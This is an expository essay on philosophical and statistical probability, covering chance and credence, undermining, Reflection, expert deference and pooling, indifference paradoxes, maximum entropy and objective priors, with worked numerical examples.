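Suppose a coin has a chance of either 0.5 or 0.8 of landing heads on each toss, regardless of the other tosses, and it lands heads on nine of ten tosses. By the Principal Principle, the probability of nine heads is 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.010, if the chance is 0.5, and 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 0.268, if the chance is 0.8. Everyone who accepts the principle must therefore use the same Bayes factor, about 27 in favour of 0.8. Without the principle, coherent people could assign these likelihoods almost any values.

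The principle doesn't settle the prior probabilities of the two chance hypotheses. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 that the chance was 0.8 now has a credence of about 0.96, and someone who began at 0.1 now has about 0.75. More tosses would bring their credences closer together.

De Finetti thought that the only probabilities are credences, and that talk of a coin's unknown chance is a roundabout way of describing someone's credences about a series of tosses. He proved that anyone who regards the order of the tosses in an endless series as irrelevant has the same credences about the tosses as someone who averages over the possible values of an unknown chance. She can therefore do the same calculations without believing in chances.

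Lewis replied to subjectivists like de Finetti that science needs both credence and chance, and that a single atom or coin has its chance whether or not others like it exist. De Finetti's view is simpler, but it gives two people no reason to use the same likelihoods unless their credences happen to agree.

### Undermining

Lewis's Principal Principle conflicts with the account of chance he wanted to hold. On this account, which he called Humean after David Hume, the pattern of particular events in the world's whole history determines everything else, including the chances.

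Suppose a world's history consists of ten coin tosses, and the chance of heads on each toss is the proportion of heads among the ten. Let T be the claim that this chance is 1/2. If T is true, then before the first toss the chance of ten heads is 1/1024, so the Principal Principle requires Cr(ten heads | T) = 1/1024. But ten heads would make the chance of heads 1, so T would be false. Coherence therefore requires Cr(ten heads | T) = 0. Philosophers call ten heads an undermining future, because T gives it some chance of happening, yet it would make T false.

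Declaring T inadmissible, because it carries information about the future, would block the contradiction. But on a Humean account nearly every claim about chance carries such information, so the principle would hardly ever apply.

Hall, in *Correcting the guide to objective chance* (1994), Michael Thau, and Lewis, in *Humean Supervenience debugged*, amended the principle instead. The amended principle says that the credence in A given T should equal the chance that T assigns to A *conditional on T itself*. In the miniature world, T is true only if there are exactly five heads, so the conditional chance of ten heads is 0, as coherence requires. The conditional chance that the first two tosses both land heads is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, whereas the original principle gives 1/4. In a world with a million tosses, the two answers differ by less than one in a million, which explains why the original principle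 works so well in practice.

Jenann Ismael's *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* reports that Lewis thought the amendment solved the problem only if one slightly loosened the meaning of "chance". Ismael considers that unnecessary, because a person can use information about chance without conditionalizing on a theory of chance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states her rule, a person's credence in A should be the average of the chances that the possible theories assign to A, weighted by the person's credence in each theory.

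This rule gives an absurd result in the miniature world. The proposition that all ten tosses land alike is true exactly when the chance of heads is 0 or 1, and both of those theories give it a chance of 1. Together they therefore already contribute her whole credence in the proposition to the average. Every other theory also gives the proposition some chance, so she must have a credence of 0 in all of them and be certain that the tosses will land alike. Humeans defend subtler theories than this one, but Levinstein and Jack Spencer argue that chances of this kind generally cause trouble for rules like Ismael's.

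Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, against the majority view, that Lewis's contradiction does not follow. People who regard chances as basic features of the world avoid the problem, since no run of outcomes can make their theory of chance false. Lewis found such basic features hard to believe in. In 1980 he considered the possibility that chances depend on past history in the same way in every possible world. In that case, any two reasonable people who knew all of history up to now would need the same credences, and he found it hard to believe that reason leaves so little leeway.

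### Accuracy and betting arguments for the principle

Pettigrew extended the accuracy argument for probabilism to chances. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.8, and someone has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.25 on either chance. A credence of 0.6 does better on both, with an expected penalty of 0.24 if the chance is 0.6 and 0.20 if it is 0.8. For any credence from 0.6 to 0.8, no other credence does better on both chances.

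The argument yields an exact value once it includes her credences about the chances. If her credence that the chance is 0.8 is q, her credence in heads must be 0.6 + 0.2q. Otherwise, some other set of credences will have a lower expected penalty under both possible chances. The proof reuses de Finetti's picture, with the possible chance functions in place of the possible worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it supports the Principal Principle only if a true theory of chance gives itself a chance of 1, and the theories in the miniature world do not.

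*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* applies the same geometry to bets. A person with a credence of 0.9 in heads will pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, though its expected payout is $60 or $80. She makes $10 if the coin lands heads, so this is not a Dutch book. But if she keeps buying such tickets, the chance that she loses money in the long run is 1.

Both arguments assume that an option is irrational if it does worse than another whatever the chances are, and this assumption is already close to the principle they are meant to support. Appealing to the long run does not remove the assumption, because inferring that a loss is certain from its having a chance of 1 already applies the Principal Principle. The arguments are more useful to someone who already believes that chances should guide her, because they show exactly how they should.

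### Deferring to one's future self

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should defer to their own future credences as well. His Reflection Principle is

Cr(A | my later credence in A will be x) = x

It follows that a person's current credence should equal her expected future credence. If she thinks tomorrow's news is equally likely to leave her credence in a strike at 0.6 or 0.2, her credence today should be 0.4. Briggs describes this in *Distorted Reflection* as treating one's future self as an expert.

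A person's future self is not always an expert she should defer to. Suppose someone expects to take a drug tomorrow that will make her sure that she can fly. Her credence that she will be able to fly, given that she will be sure of it tomorrow, should be very low. William Talbott's counterexample involves only ordinary forgetting. Someone who has just eaten eggs for breakfast is certain that she did, but she knows that in a year she will have only a moderate credence that she ate eggs this morning. This gives her no reason to lower her credence now.

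Van Fraassen defended Reflection with bets placed at different times. Suppose the drug has a 50 percent chance of working, and the person has a credence of 0.01 that she will be able to fly whether it works or not. She sells the bookmaker a $1 ticket that pays $100 if she can fly, and the sale is void if the drug fails. If the drug works, her credence rises to 0.99 and he sells the ticket back to her for $99, so she loses $98. Today he also sells her a $30 ticket that pays $60 if the drug works. In total she loses $68 if it works and $30 if it fails, though she considered every trade fair when she made it.

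Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, criticized both the principle and this kind of argument for it. The same trades would take money from a married couple who share a bank account and disagree about something, though neither need be irrational. Similarly, if a person loses money because she disagrees with her drugged self, that does not show that her present credences are at fault.

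The objection also threatens conditionalization, because the best-known betting defence of conditionalization uses trades at different times. Briggs separates conditionalization from Reflection by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe a contradiction, but a person who believes that she believes one may only be mistaken about herself. Similarly, a person who violates Reflection because she expects to take a drug doubts her future self. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) separates the two principles differently, by dropping dubious assumptions of infallibility from the argument. A person who violates Reflection but conditionalizes is then safe from a sure loss, while a person who follows any other updating rule is not.

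Van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics without relying on bets. He compared their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would derange him, and proposed the more general principle that a person's current credence must lie within the range of credences she may later have. But forgetting is a counterexample to this principle too. If a person is certain that she ate eggs but expects to forget, her current credence of 1 lies outside the range of moderate credences she may later have.

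Reflection does hold for someone who knows her present credences and is certain that she will change them only by conditionalizing on true evidence, because her expected posterior then equals her prior. Someone who will in fact conditionalize may still violate Reflection if she doesn't expect to. In the drug and breakfast cases, the person expects her credences to change in some other way.

### Experts who doubt themselves

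The rule for experts has the same form. Someone who defers completely to an expert has a credence of x in A, given that the expert's credence in A is x. This is reasonable if the expert has all the evidence she has and more, and reasons from priors she accepts. If she knows something the expert does not, she should use the credence the expert would have on learning it. For example, someone who can see it raining should not adopt a forecaster's credence of 0.1 in rain. Hall later distinguished experts who know more from experts who are better at judging evidence, and the second kind can deserve deference even when they know less.

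Complete deference fails when an expert is unsure of her own credences. Suppose a forecaster is either bold or cautious and doesn't know which. Her credence that she is bold is 0.9 if she is bold and 0.1 if she is cautious. Someone who learns that this credence is 0.9 can infer that she is bold, and so must have credence 1 that she is, but complete deference requires 0.9. The contradiction has the same source as undermining. A similar amendment removes it by requiring deference to the credence the forecaster would have if she learned whether she was bold or cautious.

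The amended rule is too weak, however. Suppose we swap the numbers, so that the forecaster has a credence of 0.9 that she is cautious when she is bold, and 0.9 that she is bold when she is cautious. She is then an anti-expert about her own state, but a person can still satisfy the rule, because it concerns only what she would think after learning that state.

Kevin Dorst and co-authors proposed a condition between the two, which they call trust. In its simplest form, it requires

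Cr(A | the expert's credence in A is at least x) ≥ x

With the original numbers, a person can meet this condition on whether the forecaster is bold if her own credence is from 0.1 to 0.9. With the swapped numbers she cannot, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in being bold would be cautious. The full condition covers estimates of any quantity, and Dorst and his co-authors proved that it is equivalent to preferring to make any decision with the expert's credences instead of one's own. For chances, Levinstein derived the simple condition from accuracy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports his result, a person meets the condition if she expects the chances to be more accurate than her own credences on every additive, continuous and strictly proper score.

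### Combining two experts

Deference to a single expert does not tell someone what to think when two experts disagree. Suppose two geologists have credences of 1 percent and 20 percent that a volcano will erupt this decade. The plain average is 10.5 percent. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The odds are 1/99 and 1/4, so the geometric mean is about 0.050, which is a probability of about 4.8 percent. (Theorems about agreement concern whether the geologists themselves should converge, which is a different matter from what a third person should think.)

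Suppose the volcano starts to tremble, and both geologists think trembling is ten times as probable if an eruption is coming as if one isn't. The order in which we pool their probabilities and update on the trembling affects the result if we use the plain average, but not if we use the geometric mean.

| | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tremor | 10.5% | 4.8% |
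| Pool, then update | 54.0% | 33.4% |
| Update, then pool | 40.3% | 33.4% |

Updating multiplies both geologists' odds by 10, so it also multiplies their geometric mean by 10. This is the main argument for the geometric mean, since it seems wrong for the answer to depend on whether someone combined the forecasts before or after the tremor.

One can defend the plain average against this objection. It is the right answer for someone who thinks that exactly one of the geologists deserves complete deference and has a credence of 1/2 in each being that one, for the same reason that Lewis averaged over chance hypotheses. After the tremor, though, she should give more weight to the geologist who thought it more likely. If a tremor has a probability of 0.5 before an eruption and 0.05 otherwise, the more worried geologist gave it a probability of 0.14 and the other 0.0545. Multiplying the equal weights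 by these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.72 and 0.28. The weighted average of the geologists' new credences is then 54.0 percent, the same as if she had averaged their credences first and then updated.

The plain average also doesn't depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose both geologists have a credence of 0.2 in an eruption, but one gives "tremors only" and "nothing" 0.4 each, while the other gives them 0.7 and 0.1. Taking geometric means over all three possibilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives an eruption a probability of 0.215, though both geologists put it at 0.2.

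The methods also treat extreme opinions differently. If the more sceptical geologist had said one in a million instead of 1 percent, the plain average would still be about 10 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.05 percent. If one geologist's credence were exactly 0, the geometric mean would also be 0, and the other's opinion would have no effect. The geometric mean is therefore a better choice when the experts' very small numbers are well founded than when they may be careless guesses.

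Neither method is right if the geologists have separate evidence. Suppose both began at 50 percent, and independent findings moved each of them to 20 percent. Each finding then had a Bayes factor of 1/4, so someone who learned both should have odds of 1/16, a probability of about 6 percent, but any average of the geologists' probabilities is 20 percent.

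## Setting a prior from symmetry or maximum entropy

A known chance or a trusted forecast can settle a person's credence, but often she has neither. Objective Bayesians think she should then have the same credence in any two propositions if her evidence supports neither more than the other. Keynes named this the principle of indifference, though he distrusted it. By this principle, someone who is about to roll a die, and knows only that it has six similar faces, should have a credence of 1/6 that it will land on six.

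*Justifying the Principle of Indifference* (Williamson 2018) distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest applies only to a person with no evidence. A stronger version applies whenever her evidence is symmetrical between the basic possibilities, and the strongest applies whenever her evidence is compatible with equal credences. Suppose she learns only that a die's chance of landing six is between 0.1 and 0.5. This singles out one face, so her evidence is not symmetrical, but it still allows a credence of 1/6 in each face. Only the strongest version requires her to have those credences.

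People nearly always have some evidence, so they need a way to recognize when it is balanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a threat of circularity. If balanced evidence just means evidence that makes the possibilities equally probable, nobody can apply the principle without already knowing the probabilities. For a die, the physical similarity of the faces provides an independent test, but many other questions have no such test.

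### Squares, cubes and chords

Suppose a person knows only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 cm long. If she spreads her credence evenly over the possible lengths, her credence that the sides are shorter than 2 cm is 1/3. But the square's area is between 1 and 16 cm², and sides shorter than 2 cm mean an area below 4 cm². If she spreads her credence evenly over the possible areas, her credence is instead 3/15, or 1/5. She seems to have no more reason to favour some lengths than to favour some areas, so the principle of indifference seems to require two different credences in the same proposition.

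Bertrand's best-known example concerns a circle with an equilateral triangle drawn inside it, its corners on the circle. Someone draws a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction evenly from the 180 degrees available. The chord is longer than the side if it falls within the middle 60 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
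- Choose a radius, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than the side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint evenly from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer than the side if the midpoint is in the inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

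One response is to weaken the principle. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) takes it to require only that credences stay the same when the circle is rotated. This permits all three of Bertrand's answers and every other number from 0 to 1. Even someone who is certain that the chord is very short, but has no opinion about its direction, meets the requirement. Weakening the principle removes the contradiction, but the principle then barely constrains the prior.

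### Invariance under a change of units

Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes looked for a symmetry that would give one answer. If a person knows nothing about an object's size, her credences about it should not depend on the unit she measures it in. If she switches to a unit twice as long, a length of 2 to 4 old units becomes a length of 1 to 2 new ones, so she should have the same credence in both ranges. For the square, this means a credence of 1/2 that the side is between 1 and 2 cm and 1/2 that it is between 2 and 4 cm.

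Areas give the same result, because the ranges from 1 to 4 cm² and from 4 to 16 cm² also have the same ratio between their ends. Her credence in a range is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio, so it is ln 2/ln 4 = 1/2 using lengths and ln 4/ln 16 = 1/2 using areas. Jeffreys also proposed a more general rule for statistical models.

The method's prior is improper over all positive lengths. This isn't a problem for the square, because its side has known limits above zero. But if a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, the ranges from 0 to half a foot and from 0 to 1 foot both have infinite weight, so the method can't assign a credence to a side being shorter than half a foot. The method also assumes ignorance of scale, but someone who knows that a length is between 1 and 4 cm already knows a good deal about its scale.

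Jaynes applied the same idea to the chord, arguing that the circle's orientation, size and position should not matter because Bertrand's problem does not specify them. If orientation and size do not matter, the credence that the chord's midpoint lies within a fraction t of the radius from the center must be t^q, for some number q. The answer to Bertrand's question is then (1/2)^q, which allows 1/2 (if q = 1) and 1/4 (if q = 2). The method that gives 1/3 does not produce a distribution of this form. Jaynes pictured someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. If moving the circle makes no difference to the pattern of chords, q must be 1, so the answer is 1/2, which agreed with the results when he threw the straws.

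*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) argues that Jaynes' straw-throwing experiment could not confirm his answer, because his mathematics already described straw-throwing. Suppose someone instead drops pebbles on the floor and draws the chord centered on each pebble. If moving the circle makes no difference to the pattern of pebbles, equal areas must be equally probable, which gives an answer of 1/4. Drory shows that all three of Bertrand's answers follow from the same symmetries, given different ways of selecting the chord. The symmetries are useful once we know how the chord was drawn, but the problem doesn't specify this.

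### Inconsistent judgements of symmetry

Roger White defended the principle in 2010 by arguing that the paradoxes arise before anyone applies it. In the cube factory case, the possible face areas fall into four equal ranges, A1 (up to a quarter of a square foot), A2, A3 and A4. A cube has a side of at most half a foot exactly when its face area is in A1. Someone who thinks her evidence is balanced over length must therefore think that it supports A1 exactly as well as "A2, A3 or A4". If she also thinks it is balanced over area, she must think that it supports A1 exactly as well as A2. So her evidence must support A2 exactly as well as "A2, A3 or A4". This is absurd, because "A2, A3 or A4" is true whenever A2 is, and in other cases too.

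White's argument does not mention credences, so a rule for turning evidence into credences cannot be the source of the problem. At least one of the two judgements about the evidence must be wrong. But the argument does not show which one, so someone facing the cube problem still doesn't know what to believe.

It also assumes that equal support carries over from one comparison to the next. This may fail if some propositions are not comparable. A person may find neither of two careers better, and still find neither better after one comes with a small pay rise. If support works the same way, her judgements about length and area may both be correct, but then they give her little reason for equal credences.

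Keynes raised a similar worry with two urns, one holding five white and five black balls, the other holding ten balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. The principle of indifference gives a credence of 1/2 in drawing white from either urn. Some Bayesians, including Joyce, think that using the same number for both hides a difference in evidence, and that a person's credence for the unknown urn may be the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of a single number.

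### Carnap's symmetry over a language

Carnap looked for symmetry in the language people use to describe the world. Two sentences that differ only in which objects they name should have the same prior, as in his treatment of three coin tosses, which he later generalized to a family of rules. Suppose that every object belongs to exactly one of k kinds, and that s_j of the s objects seen so far belong to kind j. The credence that the next object belongs to kind j should be

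(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ works like a count of imaginary earlier observations, divided equally among the kinds. If a bag contains red, blue and green marbles and six of the first ten drawn are red, the credence that the next is red is 7/13 (about 0.54) when λ is 3 and 16/40 (0.40) when λ is 30. With two kinds and λ = 2, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

Carnap had no argument for one value of λ over another. Whatever the value, the rule also gives a credence of 0 to any generalization about infinitely many objects, such as "all ravens are black", however many black ravens one has seen. Critics have objected even more strongly to the rule's dependence on language. Before any draws, it gives red a credence of 1/3 if the language has the words "red", "blue" and "green", but 1/2 if the words are "red" and "not red". Imre Lakatos objected that scientific progress often changes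 the language of science, so on Carnap's view a new vocabulary could change how well the existing evidence supports an old theory.

Particle physics suggests that reason alone cannot settle which possibilities to count. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If we count each particle's state separately, there are four arrangements, and giving them equal probabilities makes the probability that both particles are in the same state 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the probability is 2/3. These two ways of counting correspond to the two even-handed priors for coin tosses. For photons, the probability is 2/3. Electrons can never share a state, so for them it is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no known particles follow the rule that counts each one separately.

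One can reply that a person's vocabulary reflects what she has learned about which distinctions matter, so her credences ought to depend on it. This is plausible for physicists, but it gives up on a prior that doesn't depend on experience. In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) hold that all probabilities rest on equal shares among indivisible possibilities, and that people go wrong only by specifying those possibilities badly. If someone distinguishes only "the sun will rise tomorrow" and "it will not", her probability for each is 1/2, and they think the fault is in her list. But she still needs a reason to prefer a better list. For infinite lists, they rely on infinitesimals, which raise the problems of the infinite lottery.

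### Maximum entropy

The principle of indifference is no help when the evidence does favour some possibilities. In 1957, Jaynes proposed a generalization that uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a person has spread her credence. If her credences in n possibilities are p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The principle of maximum entropy requires a person to adopt the credences with the highest entropy among those compatible with her evidence. For the roll of a die, entropy ranges from 0, for certainty in one face, to ln 6 (about 1.79), for equal credences in all six. If the person's evidence permits equal credences, maximum entropy gives the same credences as the principle of indifference.

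Jaynes illustrated the method in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. In his example, someone has tossed a die many times, and we learn only that the average number of spots was 4.5, while a fair die would average about 3.5. The problem is to decide what credence to give each face on the next toss. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) describes this as a simple illustration of the procedure.

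Jaynes took the evidence to require an expected value of 4.5 for the next toss. Putting half of one's credence on four and half on five would satisfy this, but it would exclude the other faces for no reason, and its entropy is only 0.69. To find the maximum, imagine taking a tiny amount of credence e from each of faces 1 and 3 and adding 2e to face 2. The total stays at 1 and the expected value stays the same, because 1 + 3 = 2 × 2. The entropy changes by

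e × (ln p₁ + ln p₃ − 2 ln p₂)

At the maximum, neither this change nor its reverse can raise the entropy, so the part in brackets must be zero, which gives p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same reasoning applies to any three neighbouring faces, so each credence is the same multiple x of the one before it. The expected value is 3.5 when x is 1, and it rises with x, reaching 4.5 when x is about 1.449. The credences in faces 1 to 6 are then about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

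### Arguments for maximizing entropy

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson gave an axiomatic defence of a rule for moving from a prior q to new credences p that meet some constraint. The rule is to choose the p with the lowest relative entropy, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all the possibilities. This is the same as maximizing entropy if the prior is uniform, and the same as conditionalizing on E if the constraint is certainty that E is true. Shore and Johnson required the result to be unique and not to depend on the choice of coordinates. They also required the same result whether a person handles separate information about independent systems together or one system at a time, and likewise for separate parts of the list of possibilities. They argued that only their rule meets these conditions.

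Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, call such criteria plausible but not compelling. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, show how much the criteria matter. They study people who move to the credences nearest to their prior that fit the information. Many measures of nearness extend Bayes's rule equally well. These measures give the same credences for information such as "there is an 80 percent chance that the treatment works at least partly". But for information such as "A is at least twice as likely as B", two people with the same prior and the same information may end up with different credences if they use different measures. Relative entropy is the only such measure that satisfies a further independence condition.

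Williamson defends the strongest version of indifference with a worst-case argument. He considers a person who does not know what decisions she will face and wants to minimize her worst expected loss, given what she knows about the chances. He assumes that she loses nothing by fully believing a truth, that her loss grows as her credence in the truth falls and depends on no other credence, and that losses on independent matters add up. These assumptions imply the logarithmic score. He also derives, rather than assumes, that her credences are coherent.

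The same reasoning supports Jaynes's answer for the die. Each of his credences is the same multiple of the one before, so under the logarithmic score the penalty falls by an equal amount with each extra spot. The expected penalty therefore depends only on the die's average, and it is about 1.61 for all chances that average 4.5. Because the score is strictly proper, any other credences have a higher expected penalty if the chances match Jaynes's numbers, so their worst-case expected penalty is higher than his.

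If the argument uses the Brier score instead, the credences with the best worst-case score rise in equal steps rather than equal ratios.

| Credence in face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (Jaynes's answer) | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Brier score | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |

If nothing is known about the die, both scores recommend 1/6 for each face, so the argument for equal credences depends less on the choice of score than the argument for Jaynes's particular numbers does. Both arguments also depend on judging credences by their worst case, which someone who thinks the worst case unlikely may reasonably refuse to do. Williamson treats the argument as practical. Someone with no evidence about a coin has none that favours a credence of 1/2 over 0.7, so Williamson thinks the reason for choosing 1/2 must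 be caution in action, not fit with the evidence.

Another argument for indifference comes from James Hawthorne and his co-authors, who claim that anyone who accepts the Principal Principle is committed to a version of indifference. Suppose that a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads, and that a person has credence f in an unrelated proposition F, about which she has no evidence. She then learns that the coin landed heads exactly if F is true. This seems to give her no information about how the coin landed, so it seems admissible, and her credence in heads should stay at 0.8. By Bayes's theorem, her new credence is 0.8f / (0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)), which equals 0.8 only if f is 1/2.

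*The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* rejects this conclusion because the argument wrongly assumes that the information is admissible. If her credence in F is 0.9, learning that the coin lands heads if and only if F is true gives her reason to expect heads. The information is irrelevant to the toss only for someone whose credence in F is already 1/2.

### Conflict with conditionalization

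A person could also answer Jaynes's question by conditionalizing on the reported average. If she began with equal credence in every sequence of tosses, then after a long series averaging 4.5 she would be almost certain that the faces had come up in roughly Jaynes's proportions. But, as with the coin, her credence in each face on the next toss would still be 1/6. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* makes this point, and adds that even a prior that allows learning need not make her expected value equal the observed average. If she began with credence spread evenly over the die's possible biases, an average of 4.5 would give her an expected value of 4.125 after ten tosses and 4.494 after 1,000. Jaynes's constraint is therefore a good approximation only after many tosses.

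In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a deeper conflict between maximizing entropy and conditionalization. Suppose a person has a credence of 1/6 in each face of a die. She is about to learn what expected value to adopt, and will then maximize entropy. If the value is 4.5, her credence in "one or six" will rise from 1/3 to about 0.40. If it is 2.5, her credence will rise by the same amount. Every value except 3.5 raises it, because maximizing entropy makes her credence in face k proportional to xᵏ for some x, and x + x⁶ is greater than both x² + x⁵ and x³ + x⁴ unless x is 1. If she regards her future credences as the result of conditionalization, her present credence must equal her expected future credence. This is possible only if she is already certain that the value will be 3.5. Teddy Seidenfeld later criticized the method on similar grounds in a more general setting.

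Defenders can reply that an expected value constrains a person's credences and is not a proposition she could have a credence in. Williamson makes a similar simplifying assumption, that the person cannot express claims about chances or credences. That may suit a simple machine, but anyone who can wonder what she is about to be told will face the problem.

### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen described the best-known case of this kind in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. She could be in Blue or Red territory, each of which is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, so she has a credence of 1/4 in each of the four areas. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. The radio goes dead before she learns anything else. The problem is how confident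 she should now be that she is in Blue territory.

Van Fraassen found that audiences overwhelmingly say her credence in Blue should stay at 1/2, with 3/8 and 1/8 for the two Red areas. Minimizing relative entropy instead raises her credence in Blue to about 0.533. Within Red territory, credences of 3/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 0.562, the same as an even spread over e^0.562, or about 1.75, areas. Within Blue territory, credence is still spread evenly over two areas. Total entropy is highest when the credence in each territory is proportional to this number of areas, which gives Blue 2/(2 + 1.75).

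Any uneven odds would also raise her credence in Blue, since they make Red count as fewer than two areas. If she knew that a message of this form was coming with uneven odds, she could apparently raise her credence in Blue before hearing it.

The popular answer also has a difficulty, which van Fraassen credited to Peter Williams. Suppose the message is that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This seems to amount to telling her that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditionalizing on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so her credence in Blue becomes 2/3, which is also the answer relative entropy gives. A rule that kept Blue at 1/2 for all other odds would have to jump to 2/3 at this extreme.

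Grove and Halpern treat the message as a true report of what headquarters believes. In their model, Judy has a prior over headquarters' possible beliefs, conditionalizes on the report and ends up with credence 1/2 in Blue. To do this, she needs a larger set of possibilities than the four areas. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) calls the larger set the sophisticated space and the four areas the naive space. The original problem then returns, because there is no unique way to spread credence evenly over headquarters' possible beliefs, and Grove and Halpern chose one that seemed natural.

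This approach also allows too much freedom. Dominiak and colleagues prove that if we treat such information as a message and may choose any prior over messages, almost any change of credence counts as conditionalization. Measures of nearness don't settle the matter either. If we swap the old and new credences in the formula for relative entropy, the nearest credences that fit the message leave Blue at exactly 1/2.

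Grove and Halpern conclude that there is probably no mechanical rule for all such cases, and that Judy has to consider where the message came from. If headquarters would have reported the odds within Red territory whatever it believed, the popular answer is reasonable. If it mentions Red territory only when it suspects she is there, she should become less confident she is in Blue.

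## Default priors in statistics and the dispute with frequentists

Statisticians often need priors for quantities about which nobody has a considered opinion. Even when a researcher reporting a drug trial has an opinion, her readers may reject it. Many statisticians therefore use default priors, which they derive from the model of the experiment by a fixed rule, so that everyone with the same model and data reaches the same posterior. Frequentists prefer to do without priors.

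### Jeffreys's prior

Jeffreys's general rule uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in the unknown quantity. Take a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads. The logarithm of the likelihood is ln p after heads and ln(1 − p) after tails, and the slopes of these curves are 1/p and −1/(1 − p). Fisher information is the average squared slope:

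I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(p(1 − p))

Jeffreys made the prior density (the credence per unit of length) proportional to the square root of this, 1/√(p(1 − p)). The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is π, so dividing by π gives a proper prior, called Beta(1/2, 1/2). It gives a credence of about 0.2 to chances below 0.1 and the same to chances above 0.9, whereas a uniform prior gives 0.1 to each. After s heads in n tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss is (s + 1/2)/(n + 1), which is Carnap's rule with two kinds and λ = 1.

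Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior distribution however one describes the unknown quantity. If q is another way of expressing p, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to q is its slope with respect to p times dp/dq. The square root of the Fisher information therefore changes by the factor |dp/dq|, just as a probability density does when one switches from p to q.

Suppose a trait appears only in people who inherit a gene variant from both parents, so that the trait's frequency is p = q², where q is the frequency of the variant. As with the square's side and area, uniform priors on the two quantities conflict. A uniform prior on p gives a credence of 1/4 that p is below 1/4, while a uniform prior on q gives 1/2. Jeffreys's rule gives 1/3 whether it is applied to p or to q.

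Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, find little motivation for the rule in Jeffreys's book beyond this invariance. But Fisher information also measures how easily data can distinguish neighbouring values of a parameter. For one toss of a coin with probability p of heads, it is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01, since a change from 0.01 to 0.02 is much easier to detect than one from 0.50 to 0.51. Jeffreys's prior therefore gives about equal credence to intervals of p whose endpoints are equally easy to tell apart by tossing the coin.

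The rule works badly with several unknowns. For measurements with normal error, it gives a flat prior if only the mean is unknown, 1/σ if only the standard deviation σ is unknown, and 1/σ² if both are. Jeffreys abandoned his rule in the last case and used 1/σ. To see why, suppose a laboratory measures 100 objects twice each with one instrument to estimate the variance of the instrument's error. For all the unknowns together, the rule gives a prior of 1/σ¹⁰¹, and the resulting estimate tends to be about half the true variance.

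### Reference priors

In 1979, José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that maximizes the information a person can expect to gain from the data, measured by the relative entropy of her posterior with respect to her prior. This is called a reference prior. The calculation assumes that the experiment is repeated indefinitely. *Objective Priors* (2011) explains that with a fixed number of observations, the prior that maximizes expected information may put all credence on a few isolated values.

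*The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gave a rigorous definition of reference priors. In well-behaved models with one unknown, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior, so for a coin it is again Beta(1/2, 1/2). Reference priors also exist for some models that Jeffreys's rule does not cover, such as a measurement that is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ and θ².

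When there are several unknowns, Bernardo's method takes them one at a time, in an order that depends on which quantity the person wants to know, so the prior may change with the question. For the normal mean and standard deviation, the method gives the 1/σ prior that Jeffreys preferred. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun 2015) gives an example with 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. The table shows the credence that the next observation will fall in a given category.

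| Prior | Category 240 | Category 876 | Each empty category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's joint rule | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Reference prior for that category | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Compromise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00025 |

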